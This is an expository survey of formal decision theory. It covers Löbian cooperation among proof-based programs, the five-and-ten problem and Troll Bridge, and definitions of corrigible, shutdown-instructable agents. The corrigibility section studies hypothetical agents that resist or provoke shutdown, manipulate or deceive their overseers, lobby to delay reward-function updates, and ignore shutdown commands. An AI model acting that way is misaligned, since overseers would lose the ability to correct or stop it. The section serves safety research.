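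Löb's theorem can be proved by induction on this chain. Suppose □φ → φ is true at every world. At world 0, □φ is vacuously true, so φ is true. At world 1, φ is true at the only lower world, so □φ is true, and therefore φ is too. The same step works at every later world.

We calculate a match from world 0 upwards. FairBot cooperates at a world if its opponent cooperates with it at all lower worlds. PrudentBot also requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot at all lower worlds except world 0. World 0 is exempt because PrudentBot's second clause uses PA+1. In the table, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and each row gives the action of the program named first.

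| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 because even "DefectBot cooperates" is provable there. FairBot defects from world 1 onwards, and defection is its actual move. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that works out the outcomes of matches from possible-world models.

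### Mutating PrudentBot

A mutant of PrudentBot that uses PA in both clauses, instead of PA+1 in the second, no longer ignores world 0 when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| Mutant against mutant | C | D | D | D |

At world 1, the mutant checks whether its copy defects against DefectBot at world 0. The copy cooperates there, so the mutant defects against itself at world 1 and every higher world, whereas the original PrudentBot cooperates with itself at every world.

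The mutant defects against every modal agent, not only against itself. It would cooperate only with an opponent that, at world 0, cooperates with the mutant and defects against DefectBot. No modal agent can do both, because every statement is provable at world 0, so a modal agent acts the same way there whatever its opponent. The mutant is still unexploitable and still defects against CooperateBot, but only because, like DefectBot, it never cooperates with any modal agent.

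If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would have such a proof. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

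Other small changes to PrudentBot show what each condition contributes.

| Change to PrudentBot | Resulting behaviour | Conditions that kill the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the second clause | The same as FairBot | defects against CooperateBot |
| Delete the first clause | Cooperates with DefectBot | unexploitable; both conditions about copies |
| Use PA in the second clause | Defects against every modal agent | both conditions about copies |
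| Use PA+2 in the second clause | Cooperates with more agents | none |

PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, so the last mutant ignores world 1 as well as world 0. It isn't an equivalent mutant, because it behaves differently from the original against a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 onwards. Its cooperation at world 1 makes the original PrudentBot defect against it, while the mutant cooperates. Barasz and colleagues note that using a stronger system in the second clause lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it any less safe. This surviving mutant is therefore arguably an improvement on the original.

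### Telling FairBot from CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues' Theorem 4.10 shows that an agent needs some test like PrudentBot's test against DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent considers how its opponent acts towards it, but not how its opponent acts towards any third program. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

If the agent cooperates with FairBot at every world in the chain, then FairBot also cooperates with the agent at every world, as CooperateBot does. The agent has no other information about its opponent, so it cannot treat the two differently. Pretending to cooperate would not get around this, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent cooperates.

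The discussion under the post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* contains an attempt to write an agent without the third program. The post's author proposed a PrudentBot that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and would defect given a proof that PrudentBot defects. At world 0, both proofs exist, so to meet both conditions the opponent would have to cooperate and defect at the same time. The author discovered the problem after trying a simpler agent against DefectBot, and compared it to the reason the original PrudentBot needs PA+1. Adding a consistency assumption would not be enough here, because Theorem 4.10 also covers agents that reason about their own actions. Any agent of this kind that achieved mutual cooperation with FairBot would also cooperate with CooperateBot.

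### Programs with a limited search

A real program has to stop searching eventually, so Critch's version of FairBot checks only proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small, it finds no proof and behaves like DefectBot. Even a large k might seem likely to fail, since each copy seems to need a proof about the other copy's search, which concerns the first copy's search, and so on.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that avoids this regress. Let p(k) be a statement about the search limit k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself". Suppose the system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true, where f grows fast enough. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Two copies of FairBot with the same sufficiently large limit therefore cooperate. Differently written agents with different limits also cooperate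 if both limits are large enough, each agent cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and each searches longer when its opponent's code is longer.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that searches for both proofs in the same system with the same length limit, much like the mutant that uses PA twice. To cooperate with itself, this version would need a proof that another search of the same length fails. If such a proof fitted within the limit, the system could also prove in about n symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. Nobody knows whether proofs that short exist.

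If the searches fail, the limited PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs in the study, including itself. If they succeed, it cooperates with itself and with the limited FairBot. We therefore can't yet use the four conditions to judge whether this version of PrudentBot is a good agent.

Duclaux and colleagues also found an agent that looks more discriminating than it is. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and two colleagues had written in 2022 that it cooperates with CooperateBot. In fact, for a large enough search limit, it defects against any given program:

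1. Suppose DIMCID finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".
2. It then defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the conditional is true, whatever the opponent does.
3. A proof of the conditional would thus make the conditional true, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

DIMCID's test passes vacuously, and the argument does not depend on its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in the proof assistant Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) also uses Lean to verify the outcomes of matches among nine programs.

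### Opponents outside the suite

A program that most designers would accept can also fail the four conditions. A program can achieve cooperation without proofs by running its opponent's program and copying its action, but two programs that did this to each other would never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and copying its opponent otherwise. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that this program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

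The ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so it is not strictly unexploitable, and PrudentBot's original second clause would reject it. Oesterheld therefore changed the clause to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with a high enough probability. All three programs then cooperate with one another. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

Passing a test against many opponents can also be misleading. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two always take the same action against a given opponent. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they treat the two alike, and none can exploit JustBot.

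A program that is not a modal agent can exploit JustBot. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to FairBot's. JustBot proves that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates, but the opponent defects because JustBot's code is different. The same trick works on a variant of PrudentBot that checks how its opponent treats PrudentBot instead of the variant itself. That variant meets the other three conditions, and no match against a modal agent would reveal that it is exploitable.

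The list of conditions can't be replaced with a single requirement that the agent be optimal. If optimal means undominated, every modal agent qualifies. Barasz and colleagues state that for any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so neither dominates the other. For example, an opponent that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot would cooperate with FairBot and defect against PrudentBot. TrollBot, one of their own examples, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Buddy environments similarly make every policy Pareto optimal.

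WaitFairBot creates a different obstacle. It defects at every world up to and including a chosen world K. After that, it cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated with it at every world from K onwards. Up to world K, an opponent cannot distinguish it from DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every world from some point on. If K is higher than that point, the agent is already defecting at world K, so WaitFairBot defects forever. Therefore, no modal agent that defects against DefectBot can achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for every K, although CooperateBot does.

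Barasz and colleagues think that PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. They leave open whether anyone can make that judgement precise.

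## The five-and-ten problem

FairBot and PrudentBot act on proofs about an opponent. An agent can also search for proofs about its own actions, and Löb's theorem can then lead it to choose badly even without an opponent. Suppose an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has the source code of its world, including its own code. The agent looks for proofs of what each choice would yield and picks the one with the higher proven payoff, but it can still end up taking the $5 bill.

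*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a simple version of the problem. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

### A proof that makes itself true

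Let P be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is vacuously true, because the agent does not take the 10.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can prove this itself, because steps 1 to 3 depend only on the code.
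5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, although it contains no error and P is true. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, since any check of the proof will confirm it.

The fault lies in the specification, which requires the agent to take the action with the highest proved payoff. The agent obeys this rule. When it stops searching, it has proved a payoff of 5 for taking the 5 and 0 for taking the 10, so it takes the 5. A vacuity check would expose the problem. If "I get 0" is replaced with "false", the second half of P becomes "if I take the 10, then false", and PA proves that too. PA also proves that taking the 10 would yield a million dollars, but the agent stops searching before it finds that proof.

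### What the derivation needs

Step 1 assumes that the agent will find a proof of P if one exists, and will act on it. This requires that the search run long enough and that no other proof make the agent act differently first. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that an agent that stops at any proof ranking the two bills might find one in favour of the 10 before it reaches P. The step does hold if the code singles out P, but the post calls it unsurprising that an agent built to look for such an odd statement behaves oddly.

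The agent in *Embedded Agency* avoids the first difficulty because only proofs that favour taking the 5 affect its choice, so the order in which it finds them is irrelevant. *Embedded Agency* describes this asymmetry as a slight cheat. An agent that acts on any ranking it proves and tries short proofs first would take the 10, because the world is so simple that its code yields a very short proof of what each bill pays.

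Vladimir Slepnev built a concrete failing agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). UDT is updateless decision theory, which its proponents developed for situations where the world may respond to what an agent's code decides as well as to the physical effects of its actions. In Slepnev's example, a separate search program hands the agent a proof, and if the proof validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The search program looks only for a proof that taking the 5 yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent takes the 5, and the statement is true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

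Slepnev points out that a designer could end up with a similar search program by accident. If the world performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10, the intended proof about the 10 gets longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't need to include the calculation. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, showed how the search order affects the agent's choice. His agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action would yield. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. His theorem gives these results when the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10.

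| Payoff tried first for the 5 | Payoff tried first for the 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | takes the 5, after a spurious proof that the 10 yields 0 |
| 0 | 10 | takes the 10, after a spurious proof that the 5 yields 0 |
| 10 | 10 | takes the 10 |

For the top row, suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the 10. Every conditional about taking the 10 is then provable, so the agent records 0 for it and takes the 5. PA can prove that this follows, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove that the agent does not take the 10. In the middle row, the same argument works against the 5, so the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. A test that checked only the choice would pass this agent.

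### Agents that compare actions

A vacuous conditional can mislead an agent only about actions it does not take. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, uses this to explain why a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff avoids the problem. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved that if it takes the action, a fixed goal is achieved. Once it acts, the "if" part is true, so the goal follows. Slepnev's agent also needs a conditional about the action it rejects, whose "if" part is false.

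Suppose the agent's goal is to get at least 7 dollars, and it takes a bill only after proving that doing so meets the goal. It cannot take the 5, because it would first have to prove that taking the 5 yields at least 7 dollars. That statement would be false if it took the 5, and a sound proof system proves nothing false. The agent can easily prove that taking the 10 meets the goal. But someone has to choose the threshold, and if it were 4 dollars, either bill would meet the goal.

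Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best possible, but Fallenstein describes an agent that would still need to compare actions by proof. It has a fallback action and departs from it only after proving that another action yields more. If the fallback is to take the 10, this agent can prove that taking the 10 would yield 1 and take the 5 instead. The agent in *Embedded Agency* works in the same way.

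Agents that require proof before acting, like those of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, have other difficulties with Löb's theorem when they must preserve their own properties over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead considers agents that maximise expected payoff.

### The chicken rule

The best-known fix makes the agent take any action it can prove it will not take. Vladimir Nesov formulated this "chicken rule", and Slepnev used it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent there has the same kind of oracle as Benson-Tilsen's.

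1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that PA proves the action would yield.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose PA proved that taking the 10 yields 0. PA also proves, from the code of the world, that taking the 10 yields 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take the 10. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, this spurious proof does not exist.

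The rule builds a vacuity check into the agent, because "I do not take the 10" is equivalent to "if I take the 10, then false". But a conditional about an untaken action is non-vacuous only if the agent takes that action in some model of PA. The chain of worlds from the prisoner's dilemma shows where such a model comes from. The table gives each agent's action, assuming the second agent checks the 5 before the 10.

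| Agent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 if PA proves P | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Follows the chicken rule | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The agent without the rule takes the 5 at every world, so PA proves every conditional of the form "if the agent takes the 10, then X". The agent with the rule actually takes the 10, and it takes the 5 only at world 0. PA is inconsistent at that world, so it "proves" that the agent does not take the 5, and the rule makes the agent take it. Taking the 5 pays 5 there, so PA cannot prove that taking the 5 pays 0.

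Another repair is to search from the highest payoff down and take the action with the highest provable payoff. If this agent tries the 5 before the 10, it behaves exactly like the chicken-rule agent in the table. Benson-Tilsen proved that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best choice in his model, whatever the actual payoffs are. He compares it to the chicken rule, since an action that the agent could prove it won't take would seem to offer the highest payoff. He is uneasy about the chicken rule because the agent sabotages its self-knowledge, and because an agent that could edit its code might delete the rule.

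### Troll Bridge

Both repairs can make an untaken action possible only at a world where PA is inconsistent. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, builds an example on this. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. If PA is consistent, as almost everyone believes, the bridge is safe.

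Suppose the agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff and crosses if there is a tie.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | crosses | wades | wades |
| Payoff | −10 | 0 | 0 |

At world 0 everything is provable, so the two actions tie and the agent crosses. It crosses at no other world, so PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", and the agent wades. *Troll Bridge* accepts that wading is reasonable for an agent that needs proof, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. The paper objects to the agent's reasoning, because the agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed but treats the explosion as certain, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

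One reader objected that the argument depends heavily on the agent's code, and this is true of the tie-breaking rule. If the agent breaks ties by wading, it wades at world 0 and crosses safely from world 1 onwards. The post's reply is that the troll can change too. Against this mutant, it is enough for the troll to blow up the bridge whenever PA proves that the agent won't cross. The agent then crosses only at world 1, where the bridge blows up.

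In a version with probabilities, the agent makes a plainly worse choice. It assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves and normally takes the action with the higher expected payoff, wading if there is a tie. Under its chicken rule, it takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule.

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
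2. Wading yields 0, so the agent did not cross for a higher expected payoff. It must have followed the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.

So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that it does. The agent therefore wades, and it would still wade if the explosion reduced its score by only a millionth of a point. An agent that weighed a small risk of that loss against a gain of 10 would cross.

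*Troll Bridge* calls the result a catch-22, because dropping the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

### Longer searches and shorter proofs

A real program has no oracle, so it has to stop searching at some point. A fixed limit on proof length is arbitrary, but an agent with no limit may stop early at a spurious proof. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev lets the proofs determine how far to search. The agent searches until it has proved some payoff for each action. If the longest of these proofs has length L, the agent then checks all proofs shorter than about 10^L for one showing that it does not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action.

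Suppose the agent's first proof about the 10 is a spurious one that taking it yields 0. A proof-length limit of 10^L leaves ample room to prove correctly that taking it yields 10, and to combine the two results into a proof that the agent does not take the 10. Finding that proof would make the agent take the 10. This can't happen if the proof system is sound, so the spurious proof can't come first. However, this repair doesn't provide a model in which the agent takes the other bill. The agent eventually stops, so PA can prove what it does by tracing every step. The other action is possible only in the sense that any proof that the agent doesn't take it is very long.

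Slepnev expected the design to fail where a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one, though he had not found an example. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes such a gap for a different agent. The conjecture, by Scott Garrabrant, is that if PA proves "if A then B", and either does not prove "if A then not B" or needs a much longer proof for it, then B is what would happen if A were true.

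In the counterexample, the 5 pays 5, while the 10 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes the 10 if PA proves that it pays 10, and the 5 otherwise. It takes the 10 only at world 0, where the 10 pays 0. PA therefore proves "if I take the 10, I get 0" and does not prove the opposite. According to the conjecture, if the agent took the 10, it really would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent.

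A variant limits the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The proof that taking the 10 yields 0 has length proportional to log n. PA also proves that taking the 10 yields 10, by running the agent and observing that it takes the 5, but that proof must be longer than n. If it were shorter, the agent would find it and take the 10. Preferring the shorter proof therefore selects the wrong payoff.

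### Random exploration

An agent can also explore by occasionally taking an action at random. It then learns from actual cases of the action instead of depending on a strange model of arithmetic. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* applies this idea to an agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market. Without exploration, this agent can take the 5 forever, because a trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent would get little if it took the 10. The bets are void unless the agent takes the 10, so the trader never loses money and the market never corrects the error. With exploration, the agent learns to take the 10 in all but a small fraction of rounds.

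Random actions can be disastrous for an agent that makes many important decisions. Their results can also mislead the agent about the results of deliberate actions. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might profit from a one-off theft that the interviewer couldn't predict, but wouldn't be hired with a policy of stealing. *Two Major Obstacles* describes a game that pays a little for taking the 10 and much more for being predictably inclined to take the 5. Exploration doesn't affect the prediction, so the agent learns to take the 10 and misses the larger reward.

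In a version of Troll Bridge for agents that explore, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. A logical inductor agent may cross safely for a long time, receiving a reward of 10 each time, until it discovers the Löbian proof and stops. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is worthwhile.

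### Whether the conditional is to blame

A natural objection is that the designers used the wrong "if". They wanted to know what would happen if the agent took the 10, but the conditional of ordinary logic is true whenever its first half is false. Benson-Tilsen agrees that these two conditionals differ. Several readers of *A model of UDT without proof limits* proposed treating the payoff as a function of the action, evaluating it at 5 and at 10, and comparing the results, which immediately solves the five-and-ten problem.

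Slepnev replied that nothing in the world marks which part of it is the agent's action. The world may contain several copies of the agent, some with different code but the same behaviour. If the agent played a prisoner's dilemma against such a copy and chose using a function that varied only one player's move, it would defect, and so would the copy. An agent that reasons about its own action with proofs can discover that the two moves must match.

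The same ability helps in Newcomb's problem. The first box always contains $1,000, and the second contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expects the agent to take only the second. Slepnev's chicken-rule agent proves that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the second.

Replacing the conditional with conditional probability doesn't remove the difficulty. The expected payoff of an action with probability 0 is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero, and an agent that avoids such cases still fails the probabilistic Troll Bridge problem. According to *Embedded Agency*, most philosophical accounts of counterfactuals don't help either, because the agent must reason about a fixed program producing an output that it does not produce, which is logically impossible.

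The proof in the proof-length counterexample assumes that the agent takes the 10 and infers that the agent's proof search must have succeeded. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* calls this "causally backwards", since the search causes the action. To work out what an action would lead to in a causal model, an analyst first cuts the links between the action and its causes, so that imagining a different action changes only the action's effects. The post concludes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of that operation.

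## Definitions of an agent that accepts shutdown

The gap between logical and causal reasoning also matters for agents with a shutdown button. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that would make an agent accept shutdown. Their main candidate fails because an agent that uses it plans as if nobody will press the button.

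They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off and does not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. For an agent with a shutdown button, they turned this description into five criteria:

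1. The utility function gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal task.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

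In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. One utility function scores normal work and another scores shutdown. They proved that a fixed reward for shutting down can be too low or too high. The agent will give up some utility to stop the programmers from pressing the button if the reward is too low, or to make them press it if the reward is too high. In the second case, it might do harm on purpose to alarm them.

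Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this problem with an agent that runs a car factory. People will eventually press a button to stop petrol-car production, and the agent can give up a tenth of its petrol-car output to lobby for an earlier or later press. A petrol car earns the agent 2 points before the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when an electric car earned 1.5 points or less after the press, for an earlier press when it earned 2.5 or more, and not at all when it earned exactly 2.

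Designers can't rely on setting this balance in advance. As Soares and colleagues note, an agent that starts out indifferent might win the lottery, expect to achieve more by staying on, and so gain a reason to resist. The balance has to adjust to the agent's prospects. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. The AI could simply take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong considered making it indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, an agent whose button is pressed receives this payment on top of its shutdown score:

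(expected normal score, given no press) − (expected shutdown score, given a press)

Both expectations depend on the agent's first action. With this added term, the agent expects the same total utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't use resources merely to change the chance of a press. After a press it shuts down, because its last action cannot affect the added term. The first criterion therefore holds.

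The third does not. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. The agent can watch, or build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

| First action | Chance of heads, given no press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 1/2 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 1 | 10 |

The arm doesn't change the coin, but it ensures that the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent scores every action conditional on the button staying unpressed, so it builds the arm. For the same reason, it would violate the second criterion by removing an arm that pressed the button on heads.

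The fourth criterion is not met either. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them stop when someone presses the button takes slightly more effort. The agent won't make that effort, however severely the shutdown function penalises machines that keep running, because the compensating term cancels the penalty. Soares and colleagues see a tension between the fourth and fifth criteria, which do not specify how much of its normal task an agent should sacrifice to remain easy to shut down.

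A later design, causal indifference, fixes the problems in both examples. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an agent that evaluates its plans in two imagined cases, in which an outside intervention sets the request to "continue" or to "shut down". A request set this way gives the agent no information about the coin, so building the arm is worth 5 points, the same as watching. The "shut down" case gives the agent a reason to build machines that stop, but neither case gives it a reason to keep the human properly informed.

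### Meeting every criterion and still lobbying

Holtman's second design, in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), lets people upload a new reward function through an input terminal. A balancing term compensates the agent for each change. Holtman proved that the agent always acts as if its current reward function will never change. He also proved that, under stated conditions, it is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. In the car factory, the agent did not lobby at any of the eight lobbying strengths he tested, whereas an agent without the balancing term lobbied at every strength above zero.

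Holtman then gave the people in the model another possible response. If the factory keeps building petrol cars for three steps after the update, they conclude that something is broken and disable the petrol machinery. The real agent switches to electric cars at once, so this never happens. But the agent plans as if its reward function will never change, and in that imagined future it ignores the update and loses the machinery. Delaying the update would delay that loss, so the agent lobbies at strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, where a strength of 0.4 means that each lobbying action delays the update by 0.4 steps.

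Holtman writes that this agent provably satisfies all five of the 2015 criteria and a sixth of his own, but is less corrigible than we would like. The proof of indifference shows that the agent acts the same in worlds that differ only in what controls the terminal's signals. The agent still lobbies to protect its machinery, which the proof does not cover because the machinery is not a signal.

Holtman accepts this limitation because nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation, while the compensating reward needs only signals that are easy to supply. He finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappeared at strengths of 1 and above, but the agent still plans to lobby after the update, in the future that never happens. Planning for that future is also wasteful. In another simulation, just before the update, the agent stopped production to build petrol machinery that it never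 used.

### Agents that learn what people want

Another approach is to leave the agent uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such an agent can have a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence that shutting down is best. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested this idea on agents with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which an agent learns a human's goals while helping to achieve them.)

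In Carey's model, a safe action earns the human 1 point. A risky action earns 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the agent's reward model has a sign error, so the agent believes the risky action earns 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. Even with the best possible instructions, the human loses about 1 point on average.

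Carey then added a shutdown option, worth 0 to the human, and tried several ways of getting the faulty agent to use it.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | It ignores the command |
| Fixed code makes it obey | It shuts down, and the human can gain 0.9 points on average |
| Fixed code, but the agent can avoid the place where the command works | It avoids that place |
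| Fixed code and a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down, but so does an agent without the error, and the human gains nothing |
| Fixed code and a payment equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned | It avoids the place if doing so earns it even slightly more |

The earlier theorems still hold despite these examples, because they assume that the agent draws correct conclusions about the human's goals from what it observes. Carey acknowledges this but argues that a shutdown button is for cases where the other safeguards have failed. Designers would hardly need one if they could be sure that the agent's reward model and starting beliefs contained no errors. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

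The large reward for shutting down produces an agent that has the goal of being shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends such agents. An agent with access to its own off-button would press it, and if it learned to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent without access would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. But an agent that shuts down at once fails the fifth criterion, because it does no work.

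### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt replaced the criteria about incentives with conditions on what an agent does and what follows from it. In their model, the agent acts, the human may request shutdown, and the agent responds. The model then records whether the agent and any agents it created have shut down, and how good the outcome is for the human. Zero is a neutral outcome. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

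- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and all the agents it created shut down. This must also hold for requests that the human would never actually make.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that the expected outcome is worse than shutdown. The agent has to ensure this, for instance by not deceiving them.
- Caution: the expected outcome of shutting the agent down is at least neutral.

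Removing any one condition lets a bad agent pass.

| Condition removed | Bad agent that passes |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The human sees the harm and requests shutdown, but the agent ignores the request |
| Vigilance | The agent obeys every request, but manipulates the human into not making one |
| Caution | The agent obeys an attentive human, but has made itself indispensable |

If the definition omits obedience, the defiant agent from the button example satisfies it. To show why the definition also needs vigilance, Carey and Everitt give a model in which the human is equally likely to want the agent on or off. An agent built with utility indifference obeys but manipulates the human, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown when they want it. The human loses 4 points each time this happens, and the average outcome is −1/4, which is worse than shutting down. Causal indifference leads to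 the same behaviour, although it solved the problems with the coin and the construction machines.

Without caution, an agent can meet the other two conditions and still leave the human worse off than if it had never existed. For example, it might take over a power grid so that the human loses 5 points if the agent is left on and 10 if it is turned off. An attentive human would leave it on, and the agent would obey if asked to stop.

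Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected outcome is at least neutral. If the human expects an outcome worse than shutdown, vigilance ensures that they request shutdown and obedience ensures that they get it. Otherwise, the expected outcome is at least as good as shutdown. Caution ensures that shutdown is at least neutral on average.

The formal version of vigilance holds vacuously for every obedient agent that meets it. The expected outcome already takes the human's own request into account, so if the human would request shutdown and the agent would obey, the outcome is shutdown, and the "if" part of the condition, which requires an outcome worse than shutdown, is never true. This is harmless because the condition still rules out the manipulative agent, whose human expects something worse than shutdown and lets the agent run. For obedient agents, the condition could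 just require that the human never has reason to expect an outcome worse than shutdown.

A more serious problem is that an agent that is always off can count as shutdown instructable. It obeys every request, its outcome is never worse than shutdown, and it is cautious as long as being off does no harm. The guarantee of a neutral outcome holds, but the definition does not require the agent to be useful.

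Even an agent that knows what the human wants can do harm if it is disobedient and the human's wishes change. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user requests, so that it shuts down exactly when the user would benefit. It does no harm given the user's present wishes, but if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the average outcome falls to −1, while shutdown would give 0. They proved that an agent does at least as well as shutdown, under every change of wishes that preserves the human's vigilance, if and only if it meets the obedience and vigilance conditions.

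Carey and Everitt's definition still permits some manipulation. An agent may influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to compensate. They give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. They defined the property by behaviour rather than intent partly because behaviour is easier to test.

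Designers also can't check vigilance and caution directly without knowing what is good for the human. If they knew that, they could build an agent to pursue it, and shutdown requests would matter much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects.

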